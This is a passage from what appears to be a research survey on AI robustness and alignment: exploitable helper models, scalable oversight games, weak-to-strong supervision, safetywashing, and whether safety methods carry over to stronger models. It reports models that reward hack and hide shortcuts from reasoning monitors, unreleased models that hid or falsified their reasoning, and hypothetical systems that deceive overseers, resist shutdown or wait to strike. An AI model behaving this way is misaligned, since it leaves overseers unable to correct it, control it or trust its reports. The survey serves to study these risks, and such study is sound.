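| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | More than 100 | More than 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Extra computation helped most where the model was already fairly robust. With light adversarial training, it helped against changes not too far from those seen in training, but much less against larger ones. The set-up is artificial, since a developer with a correct description of the image would hardly need the model to identify the object. But McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern on 200 images altered to fool other models. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy from 62% to 73% in the model with extensive adversarial training, and from 38%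 to 44.5% in the model with none. In a harder version of the test, a much larger model with 90 billion parameters and no known adversarial training improved only from 27% to 27.5%.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A model told to ignore a marked passage has a clear rule, and more reasoning helps it follow that rule. When the rule is unclear, an attacker can look for a request that the rule doesn't cover. In the tests with wrong labels, a model could also do well by being good at the task. Howe and colleagues, by contrast, counted only attacks on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

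The attackers also differed in how hard they searched for weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues corrupted a share of the labels without searching for the most damaging examples to corrupt. KataGo's adversaries trained against KataGo itself, and the token attacks used the target model's own calculations. A system can improve more against a fixed disturbance than against an attacker who adapts to that system.

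Finally, how much more robust a larger model looks can depend on how a study measures the attacker's budget. Suppose a larger model withstands 1.4 times as many steps of an attack, and each step takes 14 times as much computation because the attacker has to run the larger model. The larger model then looks slightly more robust if the study limits the number of steps, but about 20 times as robust if it limits computation. This extra computation per step probably accounts for much of the twentyfold rise for optimised tokens, since each step runs the target model more than 100 times and a model with 7 billion parameters has 14 times as many as one with 0.5 billion.

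The results suggest that capability strengthens other defences more reliably than it replaces them. Larger models learn more from each round of adversarial training, and reasoning helps most when a model has a clear rule and still understands the attacked input. Jailbreak prices for recent leading models also fit this view. They range from $58 to more than $14,000, a gap that is easier to explain by how much developers invested in defences than by general capability, since all of these models are strong.

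### Helpers that a stronger model can exploit

In many plans for aligning advanced AI, a helper model judges, trains or checks a stronger main model. The attacker may then be the main model or, as with reward models, the training process itself. The FAR.AI essay subjectively rates five kinds of plan by how much ability and incentive the main model would have to exploit the helper.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Overall risk |
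|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification and imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for testing or inspecting the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main model's ability to exploit the helper depends on the computation available for finding a weakness and on the information it has about the helper. Its incentive to do so is highest when training rewards it for the helper's approval. People can correct the helper's errors as they notice them, but the main model may find new ones faster. Scalable oversight methods, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, make it harder to fool people, but they don't protect against an output that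 fools both the person and the helper.

Imitation gives a model little incentive to exploit anything, because training rewards it only for matching the examples. But imitation alone doesn't take a model much beyond human ability. Amplification is meant to go further by having an imitating model send smaller questions to copies of itself, then training a new model to imitate the combined result. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, but it also has detailed information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could corrupt all the answers that depend on it.

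A tool used only for inspection gives the main model no direct training signal, so the model can't learn to evade it through repeated attempts. There is still some indirect pressure towards evasion if developers keep changing the training until the tool stops flagging problems. A model that knows about the inspection and has long-term goals may also try to pass it.

A helper model's weakness does more harm in training than in a final check. Suppose a code reviewer misses one disguised fault in 10,000. If a code-writing model submits a million such faults during training, the reviewer will approve about 100 of them, and each approval will reward the model for hiding faults in that way. If the company instead uses the reviewer only to check the finished model's work, and 500 disguised faults reach it, the chance that any gets through is about 5%, and a miss at that stage doesn't train the model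 to produce more.

Making the helper more robust would reduce the problem in training, but it may also make the helper less accurate. In image classification, according to the essay, a leading certified method in 2022 was only as accurate on ordinary images as undefended models had been four years earlier. A robust helper might therefore be much less capable than the main model, and a plan that used it would need robustness to relative capability.

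Adversarial training may reduce accuracy less in reward models. Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of it, and their reward model's average accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. The training reduced how often simple edits, such as swapped letters, could make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one, from 93.3% of cases to 62.7%. Replacing words with other plausible ones still worked 97% of the time, almost as often as before. Language models trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a judging model typically rated their answers better in about 46% of comparisons and worse in about 42%, with the rest tied. The gain was small, and an attacker with enough tries could still easily fool these reward models.

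### Methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI's essay therefore favours fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when the helper has weaknesses. It argues that researchers have neglected this approach, while years of work on making models robust have brought only modest progress. It acknowledges that the approach needs more development.

Based on the table of plans, a developer could start by relying more on imitation, which reduces the incentive to exploit a helper, or by limiting how often the main model can query the helper, which reduces the ability to exploit it. In the code-review example, the company could train the model on good human code and keep a separate reviewer for the final check. Training would then reward fewer misses, though neither reviewer would be more robust. But the model might learn less than it would from direct feedback, so the company would give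 up some capability for safety.

Using several helpers is another option, but only if they fail on different inputs. Two reviewers that each miss 1% of disguised faults will both miss only 0.01% if their errors are independent, but up to 1% if they share a weakness. Training can then push the main model towards the faults that both miss. The Go results suggest that shared weaknesses are common, since the ring attack worked on several programs built by different teams.

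### Whether a capable system could repair itself

The essay treats weaknesses in the main model itself as a smaller concern, because a capable, well-intentioned system might look for its own weaknesses and fix them, much as a company pays people to test its security. The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can still cheat it in limited ways.

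Even so, repair may take a lot of computation. In the nine rounds of attack and repair on KataGo, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, and new attacks still worked afterwards. A more capable system might find attacks more efficiently, but attackers could use capable systems too. The essay accepts that even superintelligent systems may never become robust. They might then keep exploiting one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to change themselves so that they no longer attack.

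Self-repair also does little to make the helper models more robust. A main model can be trusted to fix its own weaknesses only if its goals are already good, and those goals depend partly on the helpers used to train it. If it learned to exploit a reward model's errors, it may have no incentive to correct them, and greater capability would make it better at finding more.

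## Whether methods tested on present models will work on stronger ones

If an automated code reviewer has caught every known fault in the work of this year's code-writing models, its owner has some reason to trust it with next year's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at MIRI, argue that this reason is weak, and that success on current models is also weak evidence for nearly every other safety method anyone can test today. Some failures appear only in highly capable systems, and many methods work only if an overseer can still judge what the system produces. If the worst failure also can't be undone, developers won't be able to learn from it.

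### Failures that appear late

In the MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky roughly guesses that about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligent system would first appear in systems that can already deceive the people testing them. If all these problems were listed in the order in which they appear as capability grows, one of them would be deliberate deception of the programmers. With no other information about where it falls, Yudkowsky puts it in the middle of the list.

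This guess depends entirely on when deception appears as models get stronger. Current models already show evaluation awareness, which suggests that deception appears early. If so, more than half of the problems would come after it, but researchers would also have more time to study deception in weak systems.

Researchers can also try to produce a problem expected only in stronger models early, in a model too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they have predicted the right problem, reproduced it realistically, and found a solution that still works when the problem arises in a stronger model.

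In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which a system starts to work very well far outside its training. He expects its competence to carry over but its alignment to fail. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to pursue reproduction for its own sake.

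Soares's explanation is that a system learns the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done across many different tasks. He argues that nothing similar moves its aims towards the ones its designers want, because it can pursue almost any aim equally effectively. Most aims also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games. The AI follows goals stated in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in general capability, the AI still reasons well but no longer lets anyone shut it down. Soares therefore doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence in either direction.

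Evolution is a single case, and natural selection couldn't look ahead or check what people had come to want. Soares accepts that developers can do both and so have a better chance. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will do on their own and how much people will supervise them, and its author remains mostly pessimistic. There is some evidence for the optimists in the experiments where ethical advice almost eliminated Claude's misbehaviour on quite different tests. However, the improvement generalised only over a moderate distance, and the model was not superhuman.

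Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He says that he could change his mind based on a technical understanding of intelligence or on seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels. He also expects that people have already seen most of the evidence they will get in advance.

### When the overseer can't judge the output

Suppose experts can follow 95% of the code changes that this year's model writes, and find faults in 2% of those. They can follow only 60% of the changes that next year's model writes, and again find faults in 2% of those. The measured fault rate is still 2%, but it now leaves out 40% of the changes. If 10% of those are faulty, the true rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

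Yudkowsky expects this problem to be worst where AI is most useful. If people could foresee every effect of a system's plan, the system would know little about the subject that they didn't. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. That person could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet.

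Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof step by step even if they could not have found it themselves. But nobody can check a plan for reorganising a national power grid this way, because its effects depend on how millions of people and machines respond.

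### No second try

Engineers usually learn what works by watching things fail. Yudkowsky argues that they can't do this with a system capable enough to kill everyone, and can't train it by letting it act and correcting it when it does something catastrophic. They have to train it where failure is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited tries.

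Passing a test on today's models may be only weak evidence that a method will work on stronger ones. Suppose a method that will work on stronger models has a 95% chance of passing today's tests, and a method that will later fail has an 80% chance, because today's models rarely cause the problem it is meant to prevent. A developer's confidence in the method would then rise from 50% to only about 54% after a pass. Ten more tests on the same models would mostly repeat the same information. With ordinary software, a company might install the method anyway and fix whatever went wrong.

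The conclusion holds only if the failures both appear late and are irreversible. Developers could repair their methods as they went along if late failures did limited damage, and they could prepare for irreversible failures if weaker models showed milder versions of them.

### The argument from continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on the second of these possibilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They assume "approximate continuity", which means that gradual increases in computing power and research effort don't cause large jumps in general capability. If this holds, a method only has to work on the next generation of models, because developers can study each generation, find where their methods are starting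 to fail, and repair them before the next one.

Small steps in capability should also make first failures milder. The first model able to hide faults from the code reviewer would probably be bad at it. If the reviewer had an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of missing three in a row would be 0.1%. After a large jump in capability, the first such model might succeed almost every time.

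But the assumption is about inputs, not calendar time. The DeepMind paper accepts that AI may speed up AI research, so model generations could follow one another very quickly. If a thorough study takes three months and a new model arrives every six, developers can finish studying each one before the next. If one arrives every month, they will be three models behind when the study ends.

A smooth rise in capability can also cause an abrupt change in behaviour. Yudkowsky's example is a deceptive system that waits until it expects to win. If it acted only once its chance of success reached 90%, developers would see nothing while that chance rose from 10% to 89%. They would have to measure what the system could do instead of waiting for it to try. The DeepMind paper partly allows for this by recommending monitoring and access limits that would contain the harm even if a model were misaligned.

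The two sides also consider different ranges of capability. DeepMind's paper covers systems up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on non-physical tasks, while Yudkowsky is mainly worried about systems far beyond that. Studying one generation of models at a time could work for the systems the paper covers and still fail for the much stronger ones that worry Yudkowsky.

### How smooth progress has been

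Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but they caution that it is only one data point. The AI computing capacity added each quarter, one of the main inputs to AI development, has grown fairly steadily since 2024, increasing about 2.5-fold a year.

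The forum writer nostalgebraist examined the same index in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Frontier scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and the rise was roughly linear both before and after. OpenAI's models caused that change. The scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, and the frontier as a whole sped up only once, in 2024.

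These figures favour the continuity argument, because even when the pace of progress doubles and upsets forecasts, researchers still have a series of intermediate models to study. But an average over many benchmarks can hide a jump in one ability, and the ability to deceive an overseer may be the one that matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), from the evaluation group METR, also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

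Even when a model is available to test, people can miss an important property if they don't think to measure it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

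Researchers outside the leading companies can't study the strongest models. Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some interviewees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

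The sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, but if they are right, their account partly supports both arguments. Methods that were good enough for weaker models stopped being good enough, as Soares would expect. The companies also learned this by testing the models before release, as the continuity argument requires. Testing did not prevent all harm, since Mills links unreleased models to the hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a serious failure that people could still respond to.

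### Three techniques for the worst case

Christiano hopes to rule out failures of aim, even in the worst case, with three techniques he described in 2018. He assumed the model would have a much more capable overseer, which he hoped to create through amplification. Such an overseer could probably recognise a disastrous output. The task is then to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would recognise as disastrous. Christiano thought other researchers were so pessimistic partly because they imagined a model much more capable than its overseer.

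The first technique is adversarial training. Searching longer may uncover very few additional failures. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A day of searching would then reveal 16 failures, a year 24 and a century 31, while others could still occur in the world. A capable overseer makes the search more efficient, especially if it has extra information about the model. Rohin Shah, who later led the work on DeepMind's plan, thought adversarial training might succeed but that developers would find it very hard to tell whether it had. They would need a strong argument that no failure remained.

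Verification, the second technique, would extend certified defences beyond small changes to images and prove that no input leads to a bad output. But for a general-purpose model, nobody can write down exactly what counts as bad. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition, then proving that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. The verified model could then help to build the next overseer, and the process could repeat.

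Shah thought the missing definition ruled out verification unless it was combined with other methods. Most verification methods rely on quick, unlimited access to the definition, but consulting an overseer is expensive. He guessed that a guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training, and that the ratio would rise in more complex environments. At one cent per judgement, training that needs a million judgements would cost $10,000, and a guarantee that needs a thousand times as many would cost $10 million. Christiano replied that the cost might be modest if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task takes up most of its capacity.

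Transparency, the third technique, relies on interpretability. Christiano imagines aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. The people always cooperate, so the aliens learn nothing from testing their behaviour. If the aliens could read the people's thoughts, they might learn that the people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise.

Christiano thought such an inspection could be manageable because training makes a model intelligent only in the parts it uses during training. Any skilful harmful behaviour has to rely on those parts, so an overseer can watch them on the training data instead of imagining every possible input. Shah agreed that transparency makes a model safer, but saw no way to guarantee that it would reveal every failure in a form people could understand. Christiano also warned that developers who repeatedly train away visible failures may be left with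 failures they can't detect. He would treat finding even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and a reason to rework the project.

All three techniques depend on the overseer being more capable than the model. A company whose code reviewer is weaker than its code-writing model doesn't meet this condition, and the model may learn to exploit the reviewer.

### A filter that should never fail

Ziegler and colleagues (2022) tried the first technique at Redwood Research, on a task that stood in for avoiding a catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to each short story, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any sentence in which someone got hurt. The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them easily but can't define them in a formula.

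Even without adversarial training, the classifier was very reliable on ordinary stories. With a strict threshold that rejected more than half of all sentences, injuries got through about 3 times in 100,000, compared with 2,500 in 100,000 in the original stories. Finding one failure by random sampling would have cost about $10,000. A paid tester using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements found a failure in 13 minutes, for about $8.

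The team then trained the classifier on several thousand such failures. Testers then took 26 minutes to find the next failure, instead of 13. The failure rate on ordinary stories fell from about 3 to about 2 in 100,000, a difference too small to be reliable. Newer versions of the classifier withstood most of the attacks on older versions, so the training did fix the kinds of failures it covered.

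Redwood first presented this as progress, then added a note that its tone had been too positive for such weak results. The team later acknowledged that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a filter with no failures that anyone could find. One of the researchers thought larger models would learn more from each example, which fits the later finding that larger language models need fewer rounds of adversarial training.

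The result would carry over only if a future overseer could recognise a catastrophe as easily as a reader recognises an injury, and if testers could trigger the model's failures. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it might not reveal any failures, however long the testers try. Both conditions made the experiment easier than the future case, so its modest outcome gives more reason for concern than a success would have given for confidence.

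### Weak supervisors and strong students

If people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, researchers can study a similar gap today by having a weak model supervise a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, used its imperfect answers to train a larger model, and compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

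(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student model can do better than its teacher because of what it learned in earlier training. If the teacher's errors are scattered, the simplest rule that fits most of the teacher's answers may be the correct one, and the student may have already learned that rule. But if the teacher always makes the same error on one kind of question, a capable student can learn the error too. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human ratings, whose errors follow patterns that a good learner can predict.

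On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10%. Of the tasks tested, this one is closest to how developers align language models, so the 10% figure deserves more weight than the 80%.

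Burns and colleagues acknowledge two important differences between their experiments and people supervising future models. Future models may be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors, because they are trained on so much human writing. GPT-4's training data also probably included many examples of people doing the test tasks well, which would have made the right answers easier to elicit. A future model's superhuman abilities may be harder to elicit because they may appear nowhere in its training text. For the result to carry over, the stronger model would need to represent clearly what people intend, and this would have to be easier to learn than predicting their mistakes in detail.

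### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to deceive it. They score both with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating for oversight is O and the model's rating for deception is D, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − O)/400))

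They fitted each of the two ratings as a function of models' general capability. In their account, a rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

Developers could cross a large capability gap in several steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, both ratings rise point for point with capability, and the game gives the overseer a 600-point advantage. A single step then succeeds 76% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 91% of the time, and both succeed 83% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 80% because there are more chances to fail. If the game gave the overseer no advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the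 time and two steps only 6%.

The results depended heavily on the game. Across a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of this kind of nested oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% for finding back doors in code and 9.4% for a game called Wargames. The rates fell further for wider gaps. The back-door result is especially discouraging for companies that use one model to review another's code.

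These percentages would apply to future systems only if the straight lines continued beyond the models tested and the real task resembled one of the games. Each game also has a known winner, but a developer who wrongly trusts one model in the chain may never find out, and that model would then oversee all the later ones. Real developers can add defences that the games leave out, such as limits on what a model can access, so oversight might work better in practice than in the games.

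### A penalty that hid the problem

Reinforcement learning often rewards shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. In effect, training punished the model for discussing shortcuts as well as for taking them.

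According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the words in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

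If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have missed 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the later 126. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

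Yudkowsky had warned in *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The Google run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. The mechanism needs only a reward for shortcuts and a penalty for mentioning them, not a model that understands it is being watched.

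Google cites the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That rule removes the direct pressure to leave things out, but a model may learn to do so for other reasons. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

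## How research agendas choose which kind of robustness to pursue

A company that wants a more robust AI code reviewer could collect faults in rare programming languages, pay experts to disguise faults, or study how well the reviewer checks code from a much stronger model. It may not have the money or staff to do all three. Funders and research groups face the same choice on a larger scale. They mostly consider how much harm a solution would prevent, how many people already work on the problem, how much progress extra work would bring, whether anyone can measure that progress now, and whether ordinary capability work would solve the problem anyway.

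### Harm, neglect and tractability

Most of these criteria fit into a rough estimate of what one extra researcher would achieve. Let H be the harm that a full solution would prevent, s the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve, N the number of researchers already working on it, and u the chance that general progress in AI won't solve it. Then

value of one extra researcher ≈ H × (s / N) × u

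With invented numbers, the company's three options might look like this:

| Problem | H | s | N | u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in rare languages | 10 | 20% | 100 | 20% | 0.004 |
| Disguised faults | 30 | 5% | 100 | 80% | 0.012 |
| Much stronger code-writing models | 100 | 2% | 10 | 90% | 0.18 |

Work on stronger models ranks first by a wide margin, but nobody knows how much research on today's models will help with much stronger ones. If s in the last row were 0.1% instead of 2%, the value would fall to 0.009, and disguised faults would rank first.

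A problem that causes great harm doesn't necessarily need more research, because a new defence does little if companies don't use the ones they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it describes the science as fairly mature and the slow adoption of safeguards and common standards as the main obstacle.

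The main argument of DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research plan from June 2026, is that companies underfund the problems that matter most for national security because solving them brings no quick commercial return. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which companies have a commercial reason to stop. They have spent enough on defences to make some models much harder to break. They have less reason to study how a group of military AI agents could keep working after an enemy has taken over one of them.

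How neglected a field looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, describes robustness to attack as a crowded field overall. But most of that work concerned image classifiers and small changes to pixels, and few people had studied highly capable, general systems facing realistic attackers. Neglect can also be temporary, and the essay predicts that spending on robustness will rise steeply once much of the world economy depends on AI systems that attackers can exploit. If so, early work is most valuable on problems that need to be solved before that money arrives.

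FAR.AI rated the tractability of robustness to attack as low to medium. In 2022, a leading certified method could guarantee the right answer for 77.8% of ImageNet photographs under very small changes, while the best undefended model correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered photographs. For changes three times as large, which were still invisible to people, the method could guarantee the right answer for only 54.6%.

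A problem can be soluble even if progress on it is slow. For decades, codebreakers defeated every practical cipher. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor has withstood attack ever since. Tractability also depends on the goal. Nobody has built a language model that can't be jailbroken, but Casper and Mindermann say developers have made jailbreaks take much more effort. A funder may therefore consider the problem tractable if the goal is to stop amateurs, but not if it is to stop hostile governments.

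### Whether anyone can measure progress

Nobody can yet test a method on a future model, so funders who insist on measurable progress will tend to favour work on distribution shift and malicious input. Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, explicitly limits his post on research priorities to problems that suit experiments.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safetywashing* how early research on blurred and noisy images proposed scores that corrected for a model's general ability. Later work moved towards scores that rise with ability, so an improvement in general ability could be mistaken for a better defence.

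Some funders try to extend what researchers can measure. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), asks for tests that stay valid when developers or models optimise against them. It also asks what evidence would justify relying on a test in conditions where researchers haven't tried it. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) sought ways to use a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to find by sampling. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on 21 research areas.

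### Whether ordinary progress would solve the problem anyway

Safety research and capability research can each advance the other. Hendrycks therefore asks, for every research area, how much general progress would help with the problem and how much solving it would add to general capability. In his view, greater capability may make models better at deception and gaining power, so research on honesty and limiting power remains necessary.

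In 2022, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed judging research by its effect on the balance between safety and capability. Suppose every ten-point rise in capability across existing models comes with a six-point rise on a safety test. A method that adds five points of capability and three of safety leaves the balance unchanged, while one that adds three points of safety and no capability improves it. Effective robustness follows the same logic, with ordinary accuracy in place of capability.

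Ren and colleagues, among them Hendrycks and Mazeika, describe that proposal as mostly philosophical, and set out to measure which safety tests simply track capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Test 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescale the results so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.
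2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score. The combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by their results on a safety test, and compare the two rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of models and d the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties

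correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. Tests of robustness to attack fell on both sides:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
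|---|---|
| Reasoning questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% |
| The same kind of tasks with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | −42.8% |
| Optimised text added to a harmful request | −28.4% |
| Unaltered photographs that fooled older image networks | 97.9% |
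| Small pixel changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |

The correlations in the first three rows suggest that general progress will raise the scores without any work on robustness. The attacks on the language tasks hardly affected what the test measured, since the unaltered versions had a correlation of 61.7%. The photographs, natural adversarial examples that Hendrycks and colleagues collected in 2019, once exposed a distinct weakness, but results on them now follow ordinary accuracy almost exactly.

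Capability didn't help against jailbreaks or calculated pixel changes, and the more capable models did slightly worse. Ren and colleagues call these attacks "dynamic", but the jailbreaks came from a fixed collection prepared on other models. The jailbreak results therefore show how well existing attacks transfer to a new model, not how a model fares against an attacker who adapts to it. The image test is closer to an adaptive one, because it calculates the pixel changes from a network's own responses. All 63 networks in that test had undergone adversarial training, so it doesn't show how capability affects the robustness of undefended networks.

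Ren and colleagues conclude that arguments from intuition are a poor guide, because similar-sounding tests gave opposite results. Before these measurements, some people had argued that a superintelligent system would obviously not be fooled by a few altered pixels, and others that attackers would improve as fast as defenders. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave the problems that scale will solve and work on the rest.

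They would also judge a new technique by whether it makes models safer as they scale. Adversarial training may do this to some extent, since larger language models needed fewer rounds of it to reach the same robustness. If developers adopted a technique that made every larger model harder to attack, researchers could work on other problems. Even then, greater capability wouldn't necessarily reduce the total risk. On tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks, scored so that knowing less counts as safer, more capable models tended to score as less safe, with correlations of −81% to −88%.

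### Objections to the correlation method

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarising the paper, one reader objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the tests. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Suppose three older models without safety training resist 30%, 25% and 20% of attacks, in order of rising capability, and three newer, more capable models with safety training resist 70%, 65% and 60%. Within each group, the more capable models resist fewer attacks, yet the correlation between capability and resistance across all six is 54%. A funder who saw only that figure might conclude that scale was solving the problem, when all of the improvement came from safety training.

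A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and may not hold for later models. He considered them a practical starting point and thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways. According to the post, scores on a test of common misconceptions seemed less correlated with scale in weaker models than in the stronger models available in 2024.

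Another commenter pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If each stronger model scores slightly higher, from 40.1% for the weakest to 40.9% for the strongest, the correlation is 100%, but scale has solved almost none of the problem. The author accepted this too, and added that targeted safety work might still bring much larger gains in such a case. A funder should therefore look at how far scores have risen as well as at the correlation.

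The strongest models in the study included Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which predates reasoning models. Longer reasoning helps much more against planted instructions than against harmful requests, so a study of today's models might find a high correlation for prompt injection and a low one for jailbreaks.

Casper and Mindermann apply the idea to systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. They warn that methods for overseeing such systems can help with safety, but developers could also use them to build models that nobody can monitor. On this view, research on robustness to growth in capability can worsen the balance that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to improve.

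A low correlation between test scores and capability is useful evidence that a problem will last, but a high correlation is a weaker reason to stop working on it. Scores may track capability because the test doesn't measure the property it was meant to. And a hospital that uses a diagnostic model this year needs it to work with a new scanner, even if a model three years from now would handle the change without help.

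### Whether robustness will arrive in time

An essay from FAR.AI considers when, if ever, general progress and dedicated research together would make AI systems robust enough that no attacker could use them to cause a catastrophe. It gives subjective probabilities for three outcomes, relative to the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did).

| Outcome | Probability | Main reasons to expect it |
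|---|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% | A sudden insight, or steady gains as models become more competent |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% | Far more money, and AI systems that do much of the research |
| Never solved | 35% | Attackers improve as fast as defenders |

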